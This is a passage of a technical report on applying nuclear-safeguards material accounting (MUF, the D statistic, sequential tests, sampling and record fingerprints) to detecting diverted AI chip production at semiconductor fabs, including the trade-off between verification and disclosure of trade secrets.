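| 22,000 wafers (660,000 H100s) | Over 99% | 98% | 10% |
| 49,200 wafers (1,475,000 H100s) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 20% |

An honest fab has a 5% chance of an alarm, so a detection probability of 5% or 6% means the account gives almost no information. A consumption account with a 1% error could reveal production on the scale of the smuggling estimate, but not production of just one significant quantity. To detect 334 wafers with 95% probability, inspectors would need to keep the error to about 100 wafers, or 0.017% of starts. This is slightly harder than the task at Rokkasho, where a significant quantity was about 0.1% of throughput,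 compared with 0.06% here.

The smallest detectable diversion is large partly because the fab makes so many other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025. If the same share applied to the example fab, it would make 72,000 AI wafers a year, and the 19,740 wafers that a 1% account can detect would equal 27% of that output. The same four companies used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, the packaging process that joins this memory to the processor. A balance at a CoWoS plant would therefore include far fewer unrelated products.

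### Combining several accounts

Because extra wafers use more of every material, each consumption account gives its own estimate of the extra production, and an average of them should be more accurate than any one alone. The best average gives each account a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its error. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is:

combined error = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²)

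Suppose the gas account has an error of 10%, and the resist and cleaning-chemical accounts have errors of 5% each. The combined error is 1/√(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 3.3%. The gas account gets 11% of the weight and the other two get 44% each.

This reduces the smallest detectable diversion to 65,800 wafers, from 98,700 with either of the better accounts alone. The improvement is worthwhile, but the test is still nearly 200 times too coarse to detect a diversion of 334 wafers.

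The errors are also unlikely to be independent. All three accounts multiply a consumption coefficient by the number of wafer passes, and that number may come from the same software. If the software misses some passes, the fab will appear to have used too much of everything. Adding a patterned layer to the recipe without updating the coefficients would have a similar effect, because the extra layer needs resist, etching gas and cleaning.

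To see how much this matters, suppose that each account's total error stays the same but includes a shared error of 4%. The independent parts are then √(10² − 4²) = 9.2% for gas and √(5² − 4²) = 3% for each of the others. Averaging reduces only the independent parts:

combined error = √(4² + 1/(1/9.2² + 1/3² + 1/3²)) = 4.5%

The detectable diversion is now about 88,900 wafers. Combining the accounts reduces it by 10%, compared with 33% when the errors were independent. No number of additional accounts with the same shared error could reduce it below 79,000.

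A shared error also weakens the argument that an operator would struggle to explain discrepancies in several materials at once, because a miscounted batch of passes would explain them all. Inspectors should therefore check the pass count against a source that does not depend on the same software before treating agreement between accounts as strong evidence.

Adding the wafer account to the average would make the other accounts almost irrelevant, because an account with an error of 0.05% gets 10,000 times as much weight as one with an error of 5%. Consumption accounts can therefore barely improve the accuracy of an honest wafer count. They are useful if the count might be false, or if the operator is diverting materials instead of wafers.

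### When only one input is missing

Combining accounts helps detect extra wafers because making them shifts every account in the same direction. But if the operator sends only resist to a hidden fab, the gas and cleaning-chemical accounts contain no trace of it, and averaging them with the resist account dilutes the evidence.

In the example with independent errors, the resist account alone has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 16.5% of the year's resist. The combined average counts that loss at only 44% of its size, or 7.3%. With an error of 3.3% in the average, the chance of an alarm falls to 71%. For a 33% loss of gas, the chance falls further, from 95% with the gas account alone to 29% with the average.

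Inspectors should therefore test each account separately as well as the average. To keep the total false-alarm rate at no more than 5%, they could allow 1.25% for each of the four tests. The alarm threshold would rise from 1.645 to 2.24 sigma, and the smallest detectable loss of resist from 16.5% to 19.4%.

They could also compare the accounts with each other. Suppose the resist and cleaning-chemical accounts share a 4% error and have independent errors of 3% each. Subtracting one discrepancy from the other removes the shared error and leaves an error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%, less than the 5% error of the resist account alone. The detectable loss of resist falls to 14%. This comparison can't detect extra wafers, which raise both accounts equally, so the shared error still weakens the test for them.

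An operator that controls several fabs can also choose between concentrating a diversion in one fab and spreading it across them. Suppose a state has five fabs like the example, each with a wafer account error of 300 wafers. Taking 500 wafers from each would leave every fab well below its detectable diversion of 987. If inspectors added the five accounts and the errors were independent, the total would have an error of 671 wafers and a detectable diversion of about 2,200, so inspectors would have a better than 95% chance of detecting the 2,500 missing wafers.

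### Sudden and gradual diversion

Inspectors could also close the balance every month. Whether this helps depends on how errors accumulate and how quickly the operator takes the wafers.

If the example fab's account has a random error of 500 wafers a month, or 1% of monthly starts, and the errors are independent from month to month, the error for the year is 500 × √12, or about 1,730 wafers. But if a coefficient is always 1% too low, the account is off by 500 wafers in the same direction every month, which adds up to 6,000 over the year.

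If inspectors could measure the constant error and correct it, they could detect a diversion of about 5,700 wafers over the year. If they knew only that its standard deviation was 1%, the total error would be √(1,730² + 6,000²) = 6,240 wafers, and the detectable diversion would be about 20,500.

Suppose they have corrected it, and compare two ways of testing the account. The first is a single test of the annual total. The second is 12 monthly tests, with the threshold raised to 2.63 sigma so that the chance of any false alarm during the year is still 5%:

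| Diversion | Chance that the annual test detects it | Chance that at least one monthly test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 wafers in one month | 31% | 92% |
| 5,700 wafers, spread evenly over the year | 95% | 43% |

Monthly tests are much better than an annual test at detecting a sudden diversion, because the annual test adds the error from 11 other months to that of the month in which the diversion happened. They are much worse at detecting a gradual diversion, because each month's loss is smaller than the random error.

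In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, Avenhaus and Jaech examined whether dividing a nuclear account makes it more sensitive. According to a summary by Sandia National Laboratories, they found that the most powerful test for a loss spread over a fixed period in an unknown pattern uses only the total and ignores the balances in between. Dividing the plant into smaller areas does not help detect such a loss either. Smaller areas and shorter periods can still show where and when a loss happened, and they are better for detecting sudden losses. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that systematic errors do not change the conclusion.

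They also worked out which pattern of losses is hardest to detect with the best available test. Shoman describes it as taking more in periods whose errors contribute more to the uncertainty of the total. In the example, every month contributes equally, so the hardest pattern to detect is taking the same number of wafers each month. An operator taking 28 wafers a month would have enough for 10,000 H100s after a year.

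### Tests that build up evidence

Inspectors can use a sequential test, which adds up the evidence each month and raises an alarm as soon as there is enough, instead of testing each month separately or waiting until the end of the year.

In Page's test, a type of cumulative-sum test, the inspector keeps a running score:

new score = old score + (discrepancy / σ) − k, or zero if the result is negative

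The constant k is a monthly allowance for ordinary error, and an alarm occurs when the score passes a level h. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that k should be half the loss the inspector most wants to detect. The inspector then chooses h, usually by simulation, to give the required false-alarm rate over a year.

A sequential probability ratio test uses similar arithmetic but also lets the inspector conclude that nothing is missing. It compares how likely the discrepancies would be with and without a diversion of a given size. If the suspected diversion is one σ a month, each month adds (discrepancy / σ) − 0.5 to the score, which can become negative. For error rates of 5%, a score above ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 is evidence of a diversion and a score below −2.94 is evidence against one. If the score is in between, the inspector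 needs more data.

Suppose the operator starts taking 500 wafers a month in March. With σ = 500, k = 0.5 and h = 4, the scores might develop like this (all numbers assumed):

| Month | Discrepancy in wafers | Page's test | Probability ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −200 | 0 | −0.9 |
| February | 300 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| March | 700 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| April | 400 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| May | 900 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
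| June | 600 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| July | 800 | 4.4 (alarm) | 3.5 (alarm) |

No single month comes close to the monthly threshold of 1,315 wafers, but both sequential tests give an alarm in July. By then the operator has taken 2,500 wafers, enough for 75,000 working chips. The total taken passed the significant quantity before the end of March.

The two tests differ most when a diversion begins late. After a long period without one, the score of the probability ratio test may be far below zero, or the test may already have ended with the conclusion that nothing was missing. The score of Page's test never goes below zero, so a good record does not count in the operator's favour. Burr and colleagues describe Page's test as a series of probability ratio tests, each starting afresh.

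They suggest running two versions of Page's test together. A small k and large h suit gradual losses, while a large k and small h suit sudden ones. For example, with k = 2 and h = 1, a discrepancy above 3 sigma in any single month would trigger an alarm.

Commercial nuclear plants already use some of these methods. Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, describes the calculations at a Westinghouse site. Coleman values the probability ratio test because it shows when there are too few observations to draw a conclusion, but finds it hard to explain to managers and regulators. The site therefore also plots the running total of its inventory differences (another name for MUF) between limits that widen each year. This chart is easier to understand, but it doesn't show when there are too few observations. An international inspectorate would probably want a simple chart too, since it might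 have to justify an accusation to governments.

### Why one month's error affects the next

The calculations above treat each month's random error as independent, but one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If staff count 400 wafers too many at the end of March, the number of wafers recorded as missing will be 400 too low for March and 400 too high for April. Coleman notes that a healthy series therefore tends to have a saw-tooth pattern, with gains following losses.

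Stocktaking errors cancel in the running total, except those in the first and last counts. If stocktaking caused the whole monthly error of 500 wafers and every count was equally accurate, the error for the year would also be 500 wafers, instead of the 1,730 expected if monthly errors were independent. Inspectors who assumed independence would set the threshold for the annual total more than three times too high.

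A wrong coefficient has the opposite effect because it shifts every month in the same direction. Inspectors who assumed the monthly errors were independent would underestimate the error of the total and get too many false alarms. Westinghouse's simple chart adds up the variances for each year, which leaves out both effects.

A better method is to predict each balance from the earlier ones and test the difference from the prediction. Nuclear analysts divide this difference by its standard deviation and call the result SITMUF, for "standardized independent MUF". For example, if all the error comes from stocktaking and March shows an apparent loss of 400 wafers, the inspector expects an apparent gain of 200 in April. If April balances exactly, the ordinary MUF is zero but 200 wafers are unexplained. The inspector can then run Page's test on the SITMUF values.

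The adjustment also helps with a constant error, because the inspector can estimate its size a little better each month. If the random error and the unknown constant error each have a standard deviation of 500 wafers a month, the first balance has a standard deviation of 707 wafers. By the twelfth, the inspector can predict the balance with a standard deviation of 520. The smallest sudden loss that a single-month test can detect falls from about 2,300 wafers to 1,700.

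However, if an operator has taken the same amount every month since the start, the losses will look just like a constant error, and the prediction will gradually come to include them. Burr and colleagues therefore caution that the adjusted series is not better for every pattern of loss. Inspectors would still need to measure the coefficients directly.

### The limits of balancing more often

More frequent balances would let inspectors notice a large, sudden diversion sooner. They would help less with small diversions, because a shorter period does not reduce stocktaking errors. At the example fab, the error from counting every connected gas container as full was 3.5% of a month's NF3 use, but it would be 15% of a week's. Weekly balances would be worthwhile only if inspectors measured the stock more accurately.

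Coleman says that smaller areas and shorter periods quickly become too expensive to administer. A fab's tracking software could list its wafers every hour, but inspectors would still have to physically check some of the wafers. For resist and gas, they would have to check the containers in use and decide how to account for material already in the pipes.

An operator can also exploit when inspectors make their decisions. Burr and colleagues describe taking half a significant quantity in each of two years. With independent errors, an annual test has a 95% chance of detecting 5,700 wafers taken in one year. If the operator takes 2,850 in each of two years, the chance of an alarm is 50% each year, so the chance of at least one alarm is 75%. The operator has to wait twice as long, but the chips may still be useful. Inspectors could respond by carrying the running total from year to year, provided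 they also carried forward its accumulated error.

### False alarms across many accounts

A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for one account could overwhelm an inspectorate with many. Suppose inspectors watched 20 fabs, enough to cover every facility that makes cutting-edge chips, kept ten accounts at each, and tested every account monthly. They would perform 2,400 tests a year. If all the fabs were honest, they could expect:

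| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms per year | Alarm threshold | Detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 1.645 sigma | 3.29 sigma |
| 1% | 24 | 2.33 sigma | 3.97 sigma |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 3.09 sigma | 4.74 sigma |
| 0.04% | 1 | 3.35 sigma | 5.00 sigma |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm would be very weak evidence of a diversion. If one of the 20 fabs made a detectable diversion in one month of the year, more than 99% of the year's alarms would be false. Reducing the rate to 0.04% would remove nearly all the false alarms and raise the detectable diversion by only about half, from 1,645 to 2,500 wafers for an account with a monthly error of 500 wafers.

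The appeal of this trade depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which may not hold for rare events in a fab. A contaminated batch of resist or a failed gas valve can cause discrepancies far outside the usual range. If the errors followed a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), the 3.35 sigma threshold would produce about nine false alarms a year instead of one.

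Inspectors would also have to estimate sigma, and in the first years they would have little data. Burr and colleagues analyse a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where an inspector has ten paired measurements from each of three earlier visits. If the errors within and between visits are equally large, a threshold of 1.65 times the estimated sigma has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of this, the inspector must raise the multiplier to 2.94, or to 4.23 if the error between visits is four times as large as the error within them. In the latter case, taking more measurements per visit would not help much, so a new fab account would need data from many separate periods before inspectors could rely on its threshold.

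False alarms would also arrive in groups. If a fab changed a recipe without telling the inspectors, several accounts might exceed their thresholds in the same month. The inspectorate would need enough staff to handle these peaks and should investigate related alarms together.

A graded response could reduce the disruption. At the Westinghouse site, Coleman says, staff take no further action if the inventory difference is less than twice its standard error. They open an investigation if it is two to three times the standard error, and begin a more formal analysis of the cause if it is more than three times. If inspectors applied these limits to apparent losses in the 2,400 fab tests, and the errors were normally distributed, honest fabs would trigger about 51 ordinary investigations and three formal analyses a year.

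That would be manageable, but most diversions of a significant quantity would trigger neither kind of investigation. If an operator took 334 wafers in one month from an account with a monthly error of 500 wafers, the chance of any investigation would be about 9%, and the chance of a formal one about 1%.

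## False declarations and independent checks

The 3.29 sigma rule assumes that the operator's figures are wrong only by accident. An operator who has diverted material can enter whatever closing stock brings MUF to zero. Nuclear inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves and correct the balance for any difference they find.

### The D statistic

The IAEA calls this kind of falsification "diversion into D", after the statistic that can reveal it. Inspectors calculate D in three steps:

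1. They divide the material into groups of similar items, such as all the cans of oxide in the closing stock, and measure a random sample from each group.
2. For each item in the sample, they subtract their own value from the operator's. They average these differences and multiply by the number of items in the group.
3. They add the results for opening stock and receipts, and subtract the results for shipments and closing stock. The total is D.

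Subtracting D from MUF gives an estimate of the balance that the inspectors would have found with their own instruments. The IAEA (1982) shows how this works in a statistical manual for inspectors. A plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. The operator secretly removes 100, which leaves 600. If inspectors check everything and measurement is perfect, the results are:

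| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments 20 too high and closing stock 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening stock 100 too low and the true closing stock | 0 | −100 | 100 |

MUF − D equals 100 no matter how the operator arranges the false entries. The manual also reports that a single test of MUF − D is more likely to detect a diversion than separate tests of MUF and D.

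The correction can make the balance less precise, because it replaces the operator's measurements with the inspectors' own, which usually cover only a sample. In the manual's example of a plant that makes mixed plutonium-uranium fuel, the standard deviation is 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. By the 3.29 sigma rule, guarding against false records raises the detectable diversion from 10.8 kg to 15.1 kg. At a uranium fuel plant in the same manual, the two standard deviations are almost equal.

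A fab inspector could use the same correction for any material that still exists and can be counted. If the operator of the example fab hides 600 diverted wafers by declaring them as scrap, MUF is zero. But if inspectors count the scrap and find 12,000 wafers instead of the declared 12,600, D is −600 and MUF − D is 600, the number diverted.

The correction can't account for resist that has already been dispensed, because inspectors can't remeasure it as they can the bottles in the warehouse. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards and transfers to waste, that an operator can adjust to produce any MUF it likes unless somebody verifies them. A fab would have an unusually large number of these, including scrapped wafers, failed coatings, filter flushes and chamber cleans.

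### How many records to check

Suppose a store holds ten gas containers and an inspector weighs three of them, chosen at random. If two of the ten are empty, the chance that the inspector misses both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%, so the chance of finding at least one is 53%. With the same sample size, the chance is 30% if one container is empty and 92% if five are, because more false records give the inspector more chances to pick one.

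For larger stocks, the IAEA uses an approximation:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of items the operator would have to falsify. The inspector finds d by dividing the amount that matters by the amount in one item.

The example fab keeps 20,000 kg of NF3 in stock, or 100 full containers of 200 kg. Suppose that inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 2,000 kg, enough for about 6,700 wafers. The operator could take it in several ways:

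- **Emptying ten containers.** Inspectors would need to check 26 containers, but a rough check would do. The 1982 manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether it is about the right weight.
- **Taking half the gas from 20 containers.** A sample of 14 would be enough, but inspectors would have to weigh each container properly.
- **Taking 20 kg from all 100.** Every container would be short, but if each comparison of weights had a random error of 10 kg, no single result would be conclusive. The average over 14 containers would be. It would give a D of about −2,000 kg with a standard deviation of 267 kg.

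Inspectors therefore need both kinds of check, because a plan designed for one way of cheating may fail against another. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows that when some records are false, D depends on which items are in the sample, so it varies more than measurement error suggests. In the example, an inspector who considered only the 267 kg would expect 14 careful weighings to reveal any loss of 2,000 kg almost certainly. But if the operator had emptied only ten containers, there would be a 20% chance that the sample included none of those ten.

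The formula also shows that an operator could hide false records better among a larger number of wafers. Suppose an operator diverted 334 wafers, one significant quantity, and replaced them with substitutes. If the substitutes were among the example fab's scrap, inspectors would need to examine 111 wafers for a 95% chance of finding a substitute. If they were among the 150,000 new monitor wafers the fab uses each year, inspectors would need to examine 1,340.

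### Checks for a fab

The manual has an important exception. D responds only to material that the operator presents for inspection, so a container that never enters the records can disappear without affecting it. Inspectors would need other sources for those cases, and each source depends on something they would have to trust:

| Check | False entry it could expose | What inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|
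| Comparing supplier shipments with fab receipts | Deliveries left out of the account | The supplier has not agreed to give the same false figure |
| Unannounced stock counts | Stock that exists only on paper, or that the operator borrowed for the stocktaking | They can reach every store before anyone moves anything |
| Observed calibration runs | An exaggerated consumption coefficient | The machines run the same way when nobody is watching |
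| Machine logs | Invented cleans, repeats and failures | The software and sensors that produce the logs |
| Monitoring the exits | Wafers, chips or bottles leaving under a false label | The cameras and seals work, and there is no other way out |

Suppose the fab buys 1,050 containers of NF3 but declares only 1,000. The other 50 would supply about 30,000 wafers. The gas account would still balance because it omits both the purchase and the use of those 50, but the supplier's sales records would show 50 more containers than the fab declared.

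Nuclear inspectors also compare shippers' figures with receivers' figures, although measurement error complicates the comparison. In an example from the IAEA manual, a plant receives 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The shipper's figures add up to 2,116 pounds of uranium-235, and the receiver's are 3.5 pounds higher. This difference is smaller than its standard deviation of 3.8 pounds, so it gives no reason for suspicion. Fab inspectors could instead compare the serial numbers of sealed bottles and gas containers, and even one mismatch would need an explanation.

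A government could order a domestic supplier to falsify its records too. Inspectors would have more confidence in records from a foreign supplier, or from one whose production they also monitored. They would need to see the supplier's sales to all customers, since the fab could buy through another company.

Unannounced counts work best against a lasting shortage. If the operator's stock is short for only 30 days of the year, four visits at random times have a 29% chance of including at least one in that period. Twelve visits raise the chance to 64%. Inspectors should collect the operator's stock list before they choose what to count, because otherwise the operator could correct the entries they plan to check.

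Calibration runs are easier to manipulate. An operator could set the resist pumps to 1.0 ml while inspectors watched and 0.8 ml after they left, then divert the difference. The stock records would support the false figure, because 1.0 ml per coating would still leave the warehouse. Inspectors could leave sealed flow meters on some pumps, but the operator could run those at 1.0 ml and save resist on the others. To prevent this, inspectors would have to meter every pump or move the meters without notice.

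An undeclared wafer would leave log entries at all 80 layers, but the operator could delete them all with a single program. Inspectors would therefore need data from a source the operator doesn't control, such as their own exhaust sensors.

Inspectors who monitor the exits don't need to establish what happened inside the fab, but a significant quantity of wafers is small enough to hide among ordinary shipments. Its 334 wafers would fill 14 boxes of 25. If the example fab sent its monitor wafers away for polishing after each of their 1.2 million uses, it would ship about 48,000 boxes of them a year. Inspectors would have to open about 9,200 boxes, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14.

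### Fingerprints of old records

An operator might also change its records later. Suppose it diverts 600 wafers in June and learns in December that inspectors are suspicious. It could add 600 wafers to the scrap records for March, when a batch of bad resist ruined several thousand.

The proposal by nacicankaya that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records would prevent this kind of revision. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The proposed system works as follows:

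1. TSMC calculates a fingerprint for each chip's record.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair.
3. It repeats this until only one number remains, called the root. The whole structure is a Merkle tree.
4. It publishes the root and keeps the records secret. Whenever it adds a batch of chips, it publishes a new root.

If TSMC later had to prove that a particular chip was in the records, it could show the chip's record and the few fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For the example fab's 17.55 million working chips, that would take about 25 fingerprints. Web browsers already rely on the same method to check the certificates that identify websites. (Chip numbers follow a predictable pattern, so TSMC should add a secret random number to each record to stop outsiders from guessing them.)

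nacicankaya is concerned about insiders as well as governments. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Someone with similar access to the production database could erase the evidence of smuggled chips. The post argues that TSMC should publish the fingerprint soon, since people will find it more credible if it predates any dispute.

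The fingerprint can't prove that the records were complete, because a tree built from the records of 99 chips is as valid as one built from the records of 100.

Daily fingerprints of a fab's logs would still make lying harder. The operator would have to invent each false entry on the day, before knowing which records inspectors would ask to see or what they would find elsewhere. In the example, the operator could no longer add the 600 wafers to March's losses, because March's fingerprints would already be public.

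### What the accounts would give away

Chipmakers would have good reason to object to this. A consumption account requires the volume of resist per coating, the number of coatings and the gas used per clean, and a competitor could work out part of the recipe from these. Scrap and reject counts would reveal the yield, and with it much of the cost of each chip, while delivery records would identify the customers.

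A rival government could also learn how long an embargo would take to stop production, for example if a stock count showed that a fab held six weeks' supply of a resist it could buy only from abroad.

US regulators faced some of these objections even when they asked fabs for much less. EPA issued its gas-reporting rule for electronics manufacturers in December 2010, and the Semiconductor Industry Association petitioned against many of its provisions the following month. According to EPA (2013), the agency published five further actions before it completed its response. The final changes took effect in January 2014 and were partly meant to address the industry's concerns about disclosure. EPA added the option of testing exhaust stacks and let companies keep some data in their own records instead of reporting it.

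EPA had less freedom than an arms-control inspectorate, which could promise to publish nothing. The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to publish the information it collects under the relevant section, except for trade secrets and similar material, and emission data cannot be withheld under that exception. But EPA regulated companies under its own government's authority, whereas a fab's inspectors might come from a rival state.

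Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms-control agreements. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one state to see whether the other is cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit. An agreement transparent enough to work may therefore be too dangerous to accept.

They express the first requirement as a condition for a deal in which one state could secretly arm. Without inspections, the deal can last only if:

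δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the deal creates for the two states together, and so the most that the cheater could lose.
- G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed.
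- k is the cost of the attempt, and δ (slightly less than 1) reduces the value of future gains and losses.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. If we assume λ = 0.1, S = 3, G = 10, k = 0.2 and δ = 0.99, the deal lasts only if τ is at least 18%. If spies and satellites can reach that level alone, the states don't need inspections. If they can't, the state under suspicion has to let inspectors in, which may change the balance of power.

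Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, although they did accept inspections in the rare cases where the risk seemed small. (In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also persuade adversaries to take the risk of intensive verification.)

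The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, and a fab account would produce both. The trade-off still seems to apply to fabs, but not equally to every account. A wafer count would be by far the most precise account, and it would reveal the fab's output but little about its methods. Accounts based on resist and gas coefficients would detect much less, and the coefficients would reveal much more about how the fab works. A chipmaker could reasonably object to disclosing its recipes for an account that can miss tens of thousands of wafers.

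In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring AI data centres and expects the difficulty to grow. Better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also lets them infer more from harmless data, including data they collected years earlier. States may then share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

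### Ways to disclose less

The simplest concession would be to let the operator declare ranges instead of exact values. For resist, this would protect the operator's secret but greatly weaken the check. Suppose the example fab uses 0.8 ml per coating and declares a range of 0.7 to 0.9 ml. Inspectors would have to accept anything up to 0.9 ml. Over 48 million coatings, the extra 0.1 ml per coating adds up to 4,800 litres, enough for 75,000 wafers. Ranges make more sense for facts that aren't used in the calculation, such as the price of a chip.

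Another option is neutral auditors, who would see the exact figures but report only their conclusions. Ilhan and colleagues favour them partly because the industry is secretive. Both governments would have to trust the auditors, and Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may include spies. For inspections of AI code, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited communication with their home countries. The same rule could apply at a fab, but inspectors could still remember figures such as resist volumes.

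A third approach would let a fab prove that its unexplained use was below the alarm threshold without revealing its figures to anyone. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove the result of a calculation on secret data without revealing the data, so inspectors would learn only whether the fab had passed. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a similar method for chip designs, which would let a buyer check the properties of a confidential circuit before paying for it, without a trusted third party. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that rival states would verify together and use for confidential calculations. This data centre could also hold a fab's account.

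These methods would protect recipes better than ranges or auditors, but they have three weaknesses in a fab:

- **False inputs.** The proof shows that the operator did the arithmetic correctly. If the operator enters 1.0 ml instead of 0.8, the account passes. The inputs would have to come from sealed instruments that sign their own readings.
- **Repeated questions.** If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, they could find a secret value by halving the range. Seven answers would narrow a resist volume somewhere between 0.4 and 1.5 ml to within 0.01 ml. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance.
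- **Failed tests.** After an alarm, inspectors would need the details to find out what had happened. With monthly tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest fab would have a 46% chance of failing at least once a year on a single account. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 1%.

Daley says that recent work has measured and reduced this sort of leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the results would hold for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also notes that cryptography can't determine how much remaining doubt a government should tolerate.

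The best arrangement would probably combine these methods. Inspectors could have full access to wafer counts, while the coefficients stayed in a sealed computer at the fab and left it only after an alarm. The sealed instruments would be the hardest part, since each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

Even a complete and truthful account can miss a violation. TSMC made a chip for the company Sophgo on one of its 7-nanometre processes. The chip appeared to be part of the Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors from Huawei, a company the US government had blacklisted. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that Huawei obtained enough silicon for about a million 910C processors, roughly a year's supply, and that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion.

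Each of those processors contains two of the chips. At the example fab's assumed 30 working chips per wafer, two million chips would take about 67,000 wafers, or 200 times the significant quantity. None of these chips would have appeared in MUF or D. TSMC knew that it had made the chips and sent them to the customer that ordered them, but the entry for the customer's identity was false.

A contract chipmaker receives a design as a file of shapes and layers, checks that its machines can produce the chip, and makes the masks. Tom's Hardware says the file does not show who developed the chip or where it will end up. TSMC said in its annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users, and that it cannot fully ensure its chips won't be diverted.

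Governments were still trying to close this gap in 2026. In June, US senators from both parties asked for stricter rules to stop TSMC and other chipmakers from producing advanced AI chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (TechNews, *美跨黨派議員促川普政府，阻中國海外子公司向台積電下單 AI 晶片*, 2026). A member of the House called on the government to enforce an existing rule that chipmakers investigate their customers (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). By November, a new US rule had barred fabs from relying on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly stopped some deliveries as a result (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

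The November rule deals with false descriptions of the chip. Inspectors could also detect these by examining the masks, which would show that the fab was making a powerful AI processor, whoever had ordered it. To detect a false customer, they would have to follow the chips after they left the fab. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, every new AI chip would have to arrive in a declared cluster. Inspectors would easily notice if two million chips never arrived, provided that the fab's account had listed them.

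### Hidden fabs with their own suppliers

Comparing suppliers' records with fabs' records would also fail if both the supplier and the fab were secret. If a state built an undeclared fab and an undeclared plant to make its resist, every declared fab's accounts would still balance, and every declared supplier's sales would still match its customers' receipts.

Inspectors could extend the accounts to the resist makers' suppliers, and then to those companies' suppliers. But the further they went, the more ordinary the materials would become. A solvent or a cylinder of fluorine has many other uses, so inspectors could infer little about chip production from a missing tonne.

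Machines are a better place to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, ASML, makes all the world's EUV lithography machines, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. A state can't replace these suppliers as easily as it could set up a secret chemical plant. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, especially if smaller and simpler fabs become enough to supply the chips for a dangerous system. They expect even those fabs to be larger and easier to find than the data centres that would use the chips.

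Scher and Thiergart think tracking such equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years. They are less confident about what happens if a state finds another way to make the chips, and particularly worry that it might use highly capable AI to do so.
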